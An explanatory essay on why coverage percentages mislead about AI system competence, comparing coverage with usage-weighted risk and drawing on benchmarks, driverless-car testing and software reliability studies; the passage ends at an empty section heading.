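# Why coverage percentages mislead as measures of AI system competence

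## What a coverage percentage says

A coverage percentage is the stated share of scenarios, test items or cases that a system handles acceptably. A scenario is a class of situations that an evaluator treats as one item, such as a left turn across traffic or one type of customer request. Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) publish these percentages in product announcements and safety reports. They may report, for example, that a driverless car copes with 99% of driving scenarios, or that a language model answers 95% of the questions in a test. The percentage leaves out most of the facts needed to judge a system's competence, so the many readers who take 99% to mean nearly finished, or 70% to mean unreliable, can be wrong.

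For example, in October 2026 the news site Decrypt, in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...*, reported Google figures showing that AI wrote most of the production code at Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, while about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. These can both be true because the first figure counts code by who wrote it, and the second counts changes by whether a person took part. Suppose an engineer describes a fix in two sentences, a model writes 200 lines, and the engineer approves them. That adds 200 lines to the AI side of the first count and one change to the human side of the second. Someone who saw only the first figure would think the laboratory ran itself, while the second alone would suggest a weak tool. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) supports neither conclusion. It found that AI research and development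 has not sped up significantly from end to end, and that some components are becoming automated while humans remain involved.

Elon Musk, whose company Tesla sells driver-assistance software, said in January 2026 that 99% is the easy part of self-driving. That is plausible, but its meaning depends on what the 99% measures. If a car drives 99% of its miles without a mistake, it makes a mistake in one mile in every hundred. If it completes 99% of its trips without a mistake, and the trips average ten miles, it has one bad trip in every thousand miles. If it can handle 99% of the scenarios on a list, we can't calculate a failure rate without knowing how often the remaining 1% occur on the road.

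### The parts of a percentage

The meaning of a coverage percentage depends on five things: the list of scenarios, the weight given to each, the test for "handled", the sample of cases the evaluator tried, and the arrangement for cases the system does not handle. Changing any of them can change the percentage or how useful it is, even if the system stays the same.

The list determines what the percentage is measured against. EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026) reports that Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, put AI's share of the company's new code at 75% in April 2026, up from 50% the previous fall. The article also cites a Sonar survey of 1,149 technology professionals, who estimated that AI had generated or significantly assisted an average of 42% of the code they committed or contributed in 2025. These figures measure different things, so they don't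 show that Google is nearly twice as automated as other companies. Pichai's figure covers new code at one company in 2026, while Sonar's covers an earlier year and many employers, relies on personal estimates, and includes code that AI only helped with.

A coverage percentage depends on how tasks are weighted, even when everyone agrees on which tasks to count. Suppose a team makes 100 code changes in a month. An AI system makes 12 of them alone, all mechanical rewrites of 500 lines each, and people help with the other 88, which average 50 lines. The system worked alone on 12% of the changes but 58% of the lines (6,000 of 10,400). Both percentages are correct, but the first gives every change equal weight and the second gives every line equal weight, so a press office can choose which one to report.

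The test for "handled" is often the least visible part of a coverage percentage. Google counted code as AI-generated in its 75% figure even though engineers had to approve it. SWE-bench, a standard test of software engineering, has a stricter and more mechanical rule. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, a model receives a real codebase and a real bug report, and must write a change that fixes the bug and passes the project's own tests. Passing those tests is a reasonable definition of success, but a maintainer may still reject a change that is hard to read or duplicates code elsewhere in the project.

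A coverage percentage is also uncertain because it is measured on a sample. If a system succeeds on 95 of 100 test cases, its true success rate on cases of that kind could plausibly be anywhere from about 89% to 98% (a standard 95% confidence interval). With 950 successes in 1,000 cases, the range narrows to roughly 93.5% to 96%. Both ranges assume that the evaluator drew the cases at random from the population of interest, and adding more cases from the wrong population does not correct the error.

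How a system responds to requests it cannot handle may matter more than how many there are. Two AI customer service agents could both have 90% coverage even if one recognises these requests and passes them to a person, while the other answers them wrongly and closes the tickets.

In software, the remaining work falls to reviewers. Boonstra (2026), in *When AI writes the code, who reviews it?*, describes this from inside Google's Office of the CTO, where the bottleneck for shipping software moved from writing code to reviewing and integrating it. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, used records of 300 million work events at 718 firms, and estimated the effects of AI coding tools from differences in when firms adopted them. Coding productivity rose, but the gains did not fully carry over to software output. After firms adopted AI agents, reviews took longer and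 drew more comments, and a larger share of code updates needed revision.

Suppose a change once took six hours to write and two to review. AI cuts the writing to one hour, but the review grows to three. Writing is now six times as fast, but the whole job is only twice as fast, taking four hours instead of eight. If the team is short of reviewers rather than writers, it may gain nothing. The percentage of code written by AI would not show any of this, and partly for this reason, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) call for other metrics in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*. They argue that the existing data, mostly capability benchmarks, may not reflect how far AI has automated AI research in practice, or whether human oversight can keep up as that research accelerates.

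### Coverage and risk

The difference between a share of scenarios and a measure of harm is easiest to see in two formulas:

Coverage = number of listed scenarios passed ÷ number of scenarios listed

Risk = sum over all scenarios of u × f × c

In the second formula, u is a scenario's share of use, f is the probability that the system fails in that scenario, and c is the average harm from such a failure, measured in money, injuries or whatever the evaluator cares about. The shares of use add up to 1, so risk is the expected harm per case. Coverage leaves out u and c and reduces f to pass or fail.

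Under some conditions, coverage ranks systems in the same order as risk does. Suppose each system either always succeeds or always fails in a given scenario, all scenarios are equally common, and every failure does the same amount of harm, c. Risk then equals c × (1 − coverage), so the system with higher coverage always has lower risk. If some scenarios are more common than others, the evaluator can restore the match by weighting each scenario by its share of use, but failures must still be equally harmful. In both cases, the pass mark must discard nothing important.

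A system can have higher coverage than another and still fail more often. For example, a test might have ten equally common scenarios and count a scenario as passed if the system fails no more than 5% of the time. System A fails 4% of the time in every scenario, so it passes all ten and has 100% coverage. System B never fails in nine scenarios but fails 20% of the time in the tenth, so it has 90% coverage. Over 1,000 cases, System A fails 40 times and System B fails 20 times.

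Coverage and risk also rank two versions of a system the same way when the new version fails only in scenarios where the old one also failed, and no more often in any of them. Its coverage then cannot be lower and its risk cannot be higher, regardless of how the system is used or how serious each failure is. This happens when engineers fix bugs without introducing new ones.

### Ten request types

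An evaluator might list ten types of request that a company's AI agent receives from customers, such as order status, password resets and disputed charges. If the agent always fails on disputed charges and always handles the other nine types, its coverage is 90%. The share of customers it fails, however, depends on how many are disputing a charge.

| Disputed charges as a share of traffic | Request types passed | Requests handled | Failures per 10,000 requests |
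|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 9 of 10 | 70% | 3,000 |
| 10% | 9 of 10 | 90% | 1,000 |
| 1% | 9 of 10 | 99% | 100 |

The 90% test score matches the share of requests handled only in the middle row. It overstates that share in the top row and understates it in the bottom row. If each failure costs the company $5 in staff time, the risk is $1.50 per request in the top row (0.30 × 1 × $5) and 5 cents in the bottom row, a thirtyfold difference between two companies that bought the same agent based on the same score.

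Weighting by traffic can also reverse the ranking of two products. Suppose a rival agent handles disputed charges but fails on two other types, each making up 1% of traffic at the first company. It passes eight of the ten types but handles 98% of that company's requests, while the agent with the higher score handles 70%. A buyer who knows the company's operational profile, the list of situations a system meets in use with the share of each, would choose the rival, but a buyer who has only the two scores would probably choose the wrong one. This comparison treats all failures as equally serious, which understates the harm of mishandling disputed charges.

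### Three fields and their vocabulary

Engineers design a driverless car for an operational design domain, which is the set of places, roads, weather and speeds in which they intend it to operate. One domain might include the streets of a single city at speeds below 45 miles per hour, in daylight or darkness, but without snow. The car must cope with whatever happens inside the domain and should not drive itself outside it. Any coverage figure for the car is relative to its domain, so a developer can raise the figure by excluding snow, without improving the software. Excluding snow may well be the responsible choice, but 99% in a sunny suburb is a very different achievement from 99% in a northern city in January. Engineers also distinguish driverless operation from driver assistance, in which a person watches the road and takes over when necessary. That person handles the cases the software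 can't, whereas a driverless car such as Waymo's has nobody at the wheel to do so.

Developers compare language models mainly through benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. The headline result is usually the share a model gets right. Each item normally counts the same, whether users ask something like it every day or have never asked it. Anthropic calls a benchmark "saturated" when models score close to 100% on it, and developers then need harder tests or another kind of measure. One alternative is to measure the length of the tasks a model can complete, based on how long they take people. According to Anthropic, this rose from about four minutes for Claude Opus 3 in March 2024 to about an hour and a half for Claude Sonnet 3.7 a year later, and to 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 a year after that. This measure has no ceiling at 100%, but it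 needs a stated success rate, because a model that completes half of all 12-hour tasks is much less reliable than one that completes nearly all of them.

Reliability engineering is the oldest of the three fields and deals with how often equipment and services fail. Its practitioners prefer failure rates, which are always stated per unit of exposure, such as per hour, per mile, or per demand for equipment used only when needed, like an emergency brake. A pump that fails at a steady rate of 0.001 times per hour runs for 1,000 hours between failures on average. For services that should always be on, engineers count "nines". A service with two nines is available 99% of the time and down for about 88 hours a year. Three nines (99.9%) reduces that to just under nine hours, and five nines (99.999%) to about five minutes. Each additional nine removes nine-tenths of the remaining failures. On a chart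 from 0 to 100%, the step from 99% to 99.9% is barely visible, but it may take more work than everything before it, which is one reasonable reading of Musk's remark.

### The case for percentages

Evaluators still have reason to publish percentages instead of risk figures, because the risk formula needs values for u and c, and nobody may have good ones before launch. A company that has never offered an online agent can only guess how many customers will use it to dispute a charge. The cost of a failure is often even harder to estimate. An evaluator with a stake in the answer can pick a convenient number for it, whereas the equal weights in a percentage are crude but visible to everyone.

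Percentages are also easy to produce. SWE-bench uses tests that the software projects already had, so a computer can mark thousands of attempts without an expert reading them. Results can also be compared if everyone runs the same items under the same rules. If two models attempt the same 500 tasks, neither can be ahead because it got easier questions. One measure can also be compared over time. Google's rise from 50% to 75% within about half a year shows a real and rapid change in how the company produces code, as long as it counted the same way both times. It is harder to say what the 75% implies about the work of its engineers.

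Coverage percentages are probably most useful for catching regressions, meaning things that used to work and no longer do. A team that runs the same tests every night and sees its score fall from 95% to 91% knows that something broke that day and can look up which items changed. It doesn't need to know how serious each failure is or how often customers make each type of request. A rise in the total is, on its own, a less reliable sign that the product has improved. An update that fixes three request types and breaks one raises the score by two items, but the product is worse if the broken type is the one most customers use.

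## Which scenarios are counted and how they are weighted

A coverage percentage depends on how the evaluator divides the world into scenarios, so it can change even when the system doesn't. Suppose a driverless car passes eight of ten listed scenarios, or 80%. The evaluator then replaces one of the eight, driving on an empty highway in good weather, with fifty variants that combine ten speeds and five lane widths. If the car passes them all, its coverage rises to 57 of 59 scenarios, or 97%. If the evaluator had instead split a failed scenario, such as merging into heavy traffic, into fifty variants and the car had failed them all, its coverage would have fallen to 8 of 59, or 14%.

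If a system passes p of n scenarios and someone splits one of the passed scenarios into k variants that the system also passes, its coverage becomes (p + k − 1) ÷ (n + k − 1). As k grows, coverage approaches 100%, no matter how many of the original scenarios the system fails.

Splitting a scenario into variants is useful when the results could plausibly differ between them. A car may turn left safely by day and badly at night, and a single "left turn" item would hide the difference. If fifty variants always pass or fail together, listing them separately counts the same scenario fifty times.

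### How combinations multiply

An evaluator who tries to distinguish every situation that might matter will have too many to test. Suppose 20 conditions describe a driving situation, such as the weather, the light and the speed of the car ahead, and each can take 5 values. That gives 5²⁰ combinations, or about 10¹⁴. A simulator that ran a million cases per second would take about three years to run them all. Many combinations are impossible, such as snow on a hot day, and many more make no difference to the car. But even if only one in a thousand matters, about 95 billion remain.

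Testers often count smaller combinations, such as pairs of values, instead of full combinations. Twenty conditions with five values each produce 4,750 pairs, such as "low sun with a wet road", and fifty well-chosen test cases can include them all. The same fifty cases include at most 40% of the 142,500 possible triples and about one in two trillion of the full combinations. A developer could truthfully report any of these figures as the test's coverage. Covering 100% of pairs is useful if most failures come from two conditions interacting, but it gives no assurance about failures that require three.

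### Code coverage and faults

Software testers have long used "coverage" in a narrower sense. Code coverage is the share of a program's code that runs at least once during testing. A test can't find a fault in a line it never runs, but running a line doesn't always expose its faults. Suppose a function divides a restaurant bill by the number of diners. One test with four diners runs every line, so coverage is 100%, but the function still crashes if someone enters zero.

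Inozemtseva and Holmes (2014), in *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness*, measured how closely code coverage tracks the ability to find faults. They took five open-source Java programs, the largest with 724,000 lines of code, and the tests their developers had written. From these tests they drew random sets of 3, 10, 30 and so on, with 1,000 sets of each size for each program, for a total of 31,000. A tool then created thousands of altered copies of each program, each with one small change, such as a reversed condition. The researchers recorded what share of the altered copies each set caught.

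Inozemtseva and Holmes compared the coverage of test sets with the share of faults they caught, using a rank correlation, which is 1 when both measures put the sets in the same order and 0 when the orders are unrelated. Across all sizes, the correlation was high, between 0.79 and 0.95 depending on the program and the type of coverage. But larger sets run more code and also catch more faults, so size alone could produce much of this correlation. Among sets of the same size, the correlation was always lower. For the program Joda Time, it dropped from at least 0.80 to essentially zero. For Apache POI, it dropped from 0.94 to between 0.46 and 0.85, which is still informative. Stricter kinds of code coverage, such as counting the branches taken at each decision, gave almost the same results as counting lines.

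The researchers concluded that low coverage helps developers find neglected code, but that high coverage doesn't show that the tests are good, and teams shouldn't use it as a target. One weakness is that they assumed an altered copy of a program was harmless if the developers' full set of tests missed it. This excluded 35% of the copies of one program, some of which probably contained real faults.

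Holmes later co-wrote the main reply, *Revisiting the Relationship Between Fault Detection, Test Adequacy Criteria, and Test Set* (Chen, Gopinath and colleagues, 2020), which argues that holding the number of tests fixed is misleading. Developers write tests to exercise a feature or catch a known bug, and the number of tests follows from that. Because the number of tests and coverage rise together closely, fixing the number leaves little variation in coverage, which weakens its correlation with fault detection. The paper contrasts the earlier result with a study by Rahul Gopinath and colleagues from the same 2014 conference. That study compared 250 projects and found that coverage strongly predicted how many planted faults the tests caught, and that also accounting for the number of tests did not improve the prediction.

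The reply also gives the example of a real bug that 23 of a program's 6,068 tests expose. A random set containing a tenth of the tests catches this bug 91% of the time. Because nearly all sets of that size catch it, even a perfect measure of their quality could reach a correlation of only about 0.56 with catching the bug. This is a serious problem for studies that look at one bug at a time, but it matters less for Inozemtseva and Holmes, who scored each set on thousands of planted faults.

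Chen and colleagues then ran their own comparison on 231 real bugs. They added tests one at a time, keeping only those that ran code the earlier ones had not. The resulting sets were more likely to catch the bug than random sets of the same size. But when they cut a full set of tests down to a smaller one that still had complete coverage, it lost much of its ability to catch bugs. Coverage is therefore a reasonable guide to which test to add next, but 100% coverage is weak evidence that the tests are good. The same probably applies to lists of scenarios for AI systems, where evaluators can use gaps to decide what to test next but can infer little from a complete list about how thoroughly each item was tested.

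### What benchmark questions are about

Language model benchmarks rarely start from a list of situations that matter. Their designers collect questions that are available or easy to mark, and those choices determine what the final score emphasises. For comparison, the code of practice for general-purpose models under the European Union's AI Act lists 13 capabilities and 9 behavioural tendencies that developers should examine for large-scale risks. In *Bench-2-CoP*, Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025) used a language model to sort 194,955 questions from six well-known benchmarks into these 22 categories, allowing a question to count in more than one. They first checked the model's labels against experts' labels on a sample of 597 questions and found substantial agreement.

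| Category | Questions | Share of all questions | Average share per benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tendency to hallucinate (state false information as fact) | 104,640 | 53.7% | 61.6% |
| Discriminatory bias | 56,249 | 28.9% | 17.2% |
| Lack of performance reliability | 36,258 | 18.6% | 31.2% |
| Tendency to use capabilities harmfully | 1,857 | 1.0% | 12.4% |
| Offensive cyber capabilities | 31 | 0.02% | 0.02% |
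| Evading human oversight | 0 | 0% | 0% |

Four other categories also had no questions: self-replication or self-improvement, automated AI research, collusion with other AI systems, and conflict with them. A model that failed all 31 cyberattack questions would lose less than 0.02 percentage points from its overall score.

The last two columns differ because one gives every question equal weight and the other gives every benchmark equal weight. Harmful use of capabilities makes up 1% of the questions but 12.4% of the average benchmark, because nearly all the questions in that category come from one small benchmark, Humanity's Last Exam. 74% of that exam's questions were sorted into the category, which is surprising for a set of difficult academic questions and may be a labelling error. The average shares add up to about 136% because the categories overlap.

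The number of questions on a subject can also overstate how well a benchmark tests it. Most of the hallucination questions are ordinary exam questions from the MMLU benchmark, and they count because a wrong answer to a factual question is a false statement. Prandi and colleagues assign 844 questions to the risk of losing control of an AI system. Of these, 813 concern misalignment with human intent, and only 31 cover the rest of the risk. The researchers found that most of the 813 test knowledge of ethical theories from philosophy exams.

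The totals also depend on what counts as part of a benchmark. The 115,700 MMLU questions appear to include about 100,000 from an auxiliary training set that comes with the benchmark, since the test that developers report has only about 14,000. Leaving out the training questions would sharply reduce MMLU's weight in the collection, but the five empty categories would still be empty. The dangers in those categories may still be tested elsewhere, because Prandi and colleagues left out coding benchmarks and developers run separate evaluations of dangerous capabilities, such as Google's assessment of whether Gemini 4 Argon speeds up AI research. But since these six benchmarks have no questions about those dangers, a high score on them is no evidence either way.

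### Operational profiles

In *Operational Profiles in Software-Reliability Engineering* (1993), John Musa, an engineer at AT&T Bell Laboratories, described a systematic way to choose weights. A team starts with the types of customer who will acquire the system, then lists the types of user, the modes in which the system runs, the functions people need in each mode, and finally the individual operations. At each step it estimates how often each item occurs, and the result is the operational profile. Testers then choose cases at random in the same proportions, so that the failure rate in testing estimates the failure rate in use.

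Suppose the customer service agent that fails only on disputed charges works for an online marketplace. Buyers send 60% of the requests, and 2% of theirs are about disputed charges. Sellers send the other 40%, and 22% of theirs are about disputed charges. Disputed charges make up 10% of traffic (0.60 × 2% + 0.40 × 22%), so the agent handles 90% of requests. That figure is a poor estimate for either group, since the agent handles 98% of buyers' requests and 78% of sellers'.

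A profile also removes the advantage of splitting easy scenarios. If order status makes up 20% of traffic, splitting it into fifty variants leaves their combined share at 20%. The evaluator can divide the list as finely as is useful without changing the weighted score, as long as the shares and results are accurate.

If evaluators sample test cases in proportion to use, a request type that makes up 0.1% of traffic will appear about once in 1,000 cases, too rarely to estimate how often the agent fails on it. They can instead run 100 cases of each of the ten types, measure each type's failure rate, and weight it by that type's share of use. This takes the same number of tests and gives usable results for every type. A second company with different traffic can also reuse the results by applying its own shares. Developers of driverless cars face the same issue when they move to a new city with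 a different mix of roads and weather.

### Weighting safety tests by real requests

Few safety benchmarks use anything like an operational profile. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 of them. They found that 81% test only for risks that the designers had already defined, and that 79% report mainly or only the share of cases with a good or bad outcome. They propose multiplying each failure rate by how common that kind of request is among real users:

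Calibrated frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × prevalence

The refusal rate is the share of harmful test requests in a category that a model declines. Prevalence is the share of real queries that fall into that category. Together they cover the f × u part of the risk formula, but not c, which is how bad a failure is. Yu and colleagues took refusal rates for Claude 3 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from March 2024, on the AIR 2024 benchmark, and prevalences from WildChat, a collection of about a million real chatbot queries.

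The paper's main table contains an error. For violence and extremism, it lists a refusal rate of 0.806 and a prevalence of 0.79%, which imply about 1,500 cases per million queries, but the printed result is 11,500. For sexual content, the listed figures imply about 9,000, but the printed result is 1,200. The appendix shows that the refusal rates and results are in the wrong rows. Swapping the two prevalences would also make both rows consistent, but the appendix gives the same prevalences as the main table.

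| Category | Refusal rate, main table | Refusal rate, appendix | Prevalence | Printed result per million | Recomputed result per million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 0.978 | 0.978 | 0.05% | 10 | 11 |
| Hate and toxicity | 0.951 | 0.951 | 0.14% | 70 | 69 |
| Violence and extremism | 0.806 | 0.848 | 0.79% | 11,500 | 1,200 |
| Sexual content | 0.848 | 0.806 | 5.93% | 1,200 | 11,500 |

The main text also wrongly names violence and extremism as the most frequent category. Correcting this changes which category comes first but strengthens the general argument. Haiku's failure rate on sexual requests is about nine times its rate on self-harm requests, and sexual requests are about 120 times as common, so the expected number of failures is roughly a thousand times as high. The model refuses 90% of harmful requests if the four categories are counted equally, but 81% if they are weighted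 by prevalence.

Yu and colleagues' method preserves the ranking of models within each category, because the formula multiplies every model's failure rate by the same number. They write that it preserves the ranking in general, but their appendix data show that the ranking on the total can change. When the four categories are weighted equally, Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus refuses 85% of requests and Meta's small Llama 3 model, with 8 billion parameters, refuses 83%. When the categories are weighted by prevalence, Opus fails to refuse about 20,000 times per million queries and the Llama model about 13,700 times. The Llama model does better because it refuses more of the sexual requests, which are by far the most common.

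These totals are rough. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that WildChat is not a representative sample of users, and another service could have a very different mix of requests. The formula also assumes that a model refuses real requests in a category about as often as it refuses those in the benchmark, although the benchmark's requests may be more blatant or better disguised. Without c, the formula can't show whether 11 failures on self-harm matter less than 11,500 on sexual content.

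The choice of weights also depends on who needs the answer. Yu and colleagues separately tested how chatbots respond to teenagers in distress. In scenarios about suicide attempts, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 each fell below the threshold for a good response 12.5% of the time. But the researchers estimated about 46,000 such interactions a month for the OpenAI model and 2,300 for the Anthropic one, mostly because they assumed that far more teenagers use ChatGPT. They estimated that the potential harm from the OpenAI model was about 14 times as high. A parent choosing between the two models needs the failure rate, while a health agency deciding which company to approach first needs the estimated total harm.

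### Why users may meet more errors than an average suggests

An average can understate the errors that users meet even when every request type is equally common. Gans (2026), in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, explains this with a simple economic model. Tasks lie along a line, and similar tasks are close together. The AI system knows the right answer at certain points, scattered at random, and estimates the answers in between. If a task lies between known points a and b, at position x, the expected squared error is:

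(x − a) × (b − x) ÷ (b − a)

The error is zero at the known points and largest halfway between them. Averaged over a gap, it equals one-sixth of the gap's length, so longer gaps have larger average errors. Longer gaps also contain more tasks, so a randomly chosen task is more likely to fall in a long gap than in a short one. Statisticians call this the inspection paradox. Bus passengers wait longer than the timetable's average suggests for the same reason, because more of them arrive during the long intervals.

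Gans describes a bridge with one 2-metre span and one 8-metre span. The average span is 5 metres, but someone crossing the bridge walks 20% of the distance on the short span and 80% on the long one, so the average weighted by distance walked is 6.8 metres (0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8). A walker who considers anything over 6 metres unsafe would cross if given the first figure but not the second. When the known points fall completely at random, the difference is larger, and the gap around a typical task is on average twice as long as the average gap.

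The model may also explain why better systems can still surprise people. Doubling the number of supports shortens the spans to 1 metre and 4 metres. Errors halve everywhere, but the walker still covers 80% of the distance on the longer spans. Users of a new AI system may likewise find that it makes fewer mistakes overall, but that its strengths and weaknesses are just as uneven relative to each other.

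Whether this applies to a particular benchmark depends on how its designers chose the questions. The average is misleading if they gave each gap equal weight, just as a scenario list gives equal weight to a narrow task the system does well and a broad area it does badly. If they sampled tasks in proportion to how often users encounter them, the benchmark already reflects the longer gaps and the difference disappears. The difference could even reverse, because developers have good reason to collect the most training data for the tasks people most often want done, and users learn to avoid tasks on which a system has failed them. Either would leave users with fewer errors than a benchmark suggests. Gans derives the effect mathematically and doesn't measure its size in real systems.

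### One success rate for many kinds of work

In November 2026, OpenAI published success rates for the coding agents that its researchers use in *Research acceleration*. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), the agents completed without human intervention an estimated 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours in October, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%. But success rates varied widely by type of work. Between August 1 and October 18, the rate was 79% for monitoring training runs for problems and 25% for writing the code that runs finished models and serves them to users.

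A manager who planned around the 46% would expect too little of agents watching training runs and nearly twice the success they achieve on serving code. News coverage can also shift the emphasis. Udinmwen (2026) puts the best result in the headline, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, while the article's summary presents the 25% success rate as a 75% failure rate on complex coding tasks of this kind.

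The overall success rate can also change when the mix of tasks changes, even if the agents perform each task equally well. Suppose researchers gave agents only these two kinds of task, with success rates fixed at 79% for monitoring and 25% for the other. If monitoring made up 39% of the tasks, overall success would be 46%. If monitoring made up 60%, overall success would be 57%. OpenAI's real mix includes many other kinds of task, and the overall and task-specific figures cover different periods, so nobody can work out the actual mix from these numbers.

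OpenAI cautioned that the increase since March doesn't isolate a change in capability, because researchers may have changed what they assigned to agents. Researchers may have learned to assign the tasks that agents do well, which would exaggerate the improvement, or they may have trusted better agents with harder work, which would hide some of it. One remedy is to publish the success rate for each kind of task, along with an overall rate weighted by March's mix of tasks. Economists do something similar when they measure inflation with a fixed basket of goods.

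### Where usage weights fail

An operational profile describes use over some past period, and use changes after a system launches. At the marketplace above, suppose sellers grow from 40% of requests to 70%, while each group keeps asking for the same things. Disputed charges rise from 10% of traffic to 16%, and the share of requests the agent handles falls from 90% to 84%, even though the software has not changed. The company can limit the problem by recalculating the profile every month, which takes little work if it has kept the results for each request type.

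Logs also leave out people who have given up on the agent. Suppose the agent receives 1,000 requests a month and handles all of them except 100 disputed charges. If half the customers with disputes learn to phone the company instead, the agent receives 950 requests and still handles 900, so its score rises from 90% to about 95%. The company still has 100 disputes to settle, and 50 of them now come in by phone, which costs more. To avoid rewarding the agent for this, the evaluator should count everything customers needed help with, including what they took elsewhere.

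Usage weights are least useful when someone is trying to make the system fail. Suppose a bank's fraud detector makes the right decision on 99.9% of transfers, and all its errors involve one unusual pattern of payments. That pattern has a weight of 0.1% for ordinary customers, but a criminal who discovers it will use only that pattern, so its weight in the criminal's transfers is 100%. If the criminal shares the method, the overall mix of the bank's transfers changes too. Chatbots already face such users. In WildChat, about 1% of queries contain well-known jailbreak patterns, wordings meant to make a model ignore its safety rules. How often last month's users encountered a weakness is a poor guide to how often attackers will exploit it next month. It is more useful for the bank to know how much time and skill an attacker needs to find a pattern that works, and how quickly its staff would notice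 and block it.

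## Failures that testing has not yet met

An operational profile can only weight failures that an evaluator has observed. If a customer service agent passes all 500 of its test cases, every observed failure rate is zero, and so is any weighted average of those rates. The agent may still fail in use, but too rarely to have shown up in 500 attempts.

### What a perfect score rules out

Suppose a system fails on each case with probability f, independently of the other cases. The chance that it passes n cases in a row is (1 − f)ⁿ. An evaluator who has seen n passes and no failures can ask how large f would have to be to make such a clean run unlikely. The usual threshold is 5%:

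(1 − f)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − f) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When f is small, ln(1 − f) is very close to −f, so:

f ≈ 3 ÷ n

If n independent trials produce no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n, a result statisticians call the rule of three.

The bound for the agent with 500 passes is 0.6%. If it handles 10,000 requests a day, its perfect score is consistent with anywhere from zero to about 60 failures a day. To rule out failure rates above 1 in 10,000, an evaluator needs 30,000 cases without a failure. A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7/n, so 499 passes out of 500 are consistent with a failure rate of nearly 1%. These bounds assume that the cases are a random sample of the system's real use.

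*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a RAND Corporation study, applied the same reasoning to driverless cars. Road crashes in the United States killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that a driverless car is at least as safe, a developer needs 3 ÷ 0.0000000109, or about 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. Reported injuries and crashes were more common, at 77 and 190 per 100 million miles, so roughly 4 million miles without an injury, or 1.6 million without a crash, would be enough.

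These distances are minimums, because they assume a clean record. One death during the test would raise the 275 million miles to about 435 million. Measuring the death rate takes even longer than showing that it is below some limit. Kalra and Paddock calculated that estimating it to within 20% requires about 96 deaths, which at the human rate means 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same 100 cars. A car ten times as safe as a human driver would need ten times as many miles for the same precision.

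Kalra and Paddock called it "an impossible proposition" to drive that far before releasing the cars to consumers. Waymo's cars have since driven more than 270 million driverless miles, by the company's count, but most of those miles came from operating a public taxi service. Its engineers also kept changing the software, and miles driven by an old version are evidence about a new one only if the update did no harm.

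### Why testing alone cannot show very high reliability

Some systems have to be far more reliable than a car. Regulators commonly require that critical equipment on passenger aircraft cause fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that such a strict requirement is reasonable. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10% chance of at least one catastrophic failure over 30 years from a single critical system, and each aircraft carries many such systems.

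In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli of NASA calculated how long it would take to check a strict reliability requirement by running the software until it fails. In their example, the software has a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight, which means an average of ten billion hours between failures. One copy would take about 1.1 million years on average to fail. With 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would take about 114 years, and a single failure would still give only a very rough estimate of the rate.

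Developers usually fix each fault they find, and can use a reliability growth model to extrapolate from past improvement to the current failure rate. Butler and Finelli tried this on data from an earlier experiment. One program's failure probability per input was 0.98 after the first fix, 0.0026 after the third and 0.00077 after the sixth. If that trend continued, engineers would have to remove 23 bugs to meet the aircraft requirement. But the last bugs cause failures least often, so finding the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years of testing at ten inputs per second.

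Running the tests faster than real time helps only if the system normally receives inputs slowly. Butler and Finelli calculated that if each test takes a tenth of a second, a system that acts once a day could be tested to the aircraft standard in about 1.3 years. Flight control software handles ten or more inputs per second, so its tests could hardly run faster than real time.

Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion by a different route. They consider an observer who knows nothing about a program except that it has run for t₀ hours without failing. Under their assumptions, the chance that it survives another t hours is:

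t₀ ÷ (t₀ + t)

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the program has a 91% chance of surviving the next 100 hours, a 50% chance of surviving the next 1,000 and a 9% chance of surviving the next 10,000. To have a 50% chance of surviving another billion hours, it must already have run for a billion without a failure. Anyone who wants a stronger conclusion from a shorter test needs grounds for confidence other than the test.

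Littlewood and Strigini then asked where that confidence might come from. One possible source is a team's track record, but if nothing else is known, even ten successes in ten projects imply only an 11 in 12 chance that the next will succeed. A mathematical proof can show that a program matches its specification, but not that the specification describes the real world correctly. Combining several kinds of evidence supports a stronger claim than any one kind alone, but by their analysis it still falls far short of the most demanding requirements.

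The argument concerns what engineers can demonstrate before a system enters service, not whether very reliable systems can be built. American telephone switches ran complex software and reportedly met a limit of three minutes of downtime a year, until a large outage in January 1990. Engineers knew how reliable the switches were because many had been in use for a long time.

Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, looked back on the debate and found their basic message still valid. Cheaper computers had made much longer simulated tests feasible, but the doubt was now whether the test equipment and the program judging the answers were correct. They also rejected the fixed numerical limits that other writers had attributed to them, because how much dependability can be claimed varies with the system and the available evidence. Many AI systems have targets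 modest enough to test directly. A company that can tolerate one wrong answer in 1,000 needs only about 3,000 test cases with no wrong answers, provided it samples them from real requests.

### Two worlds with the same failure rate

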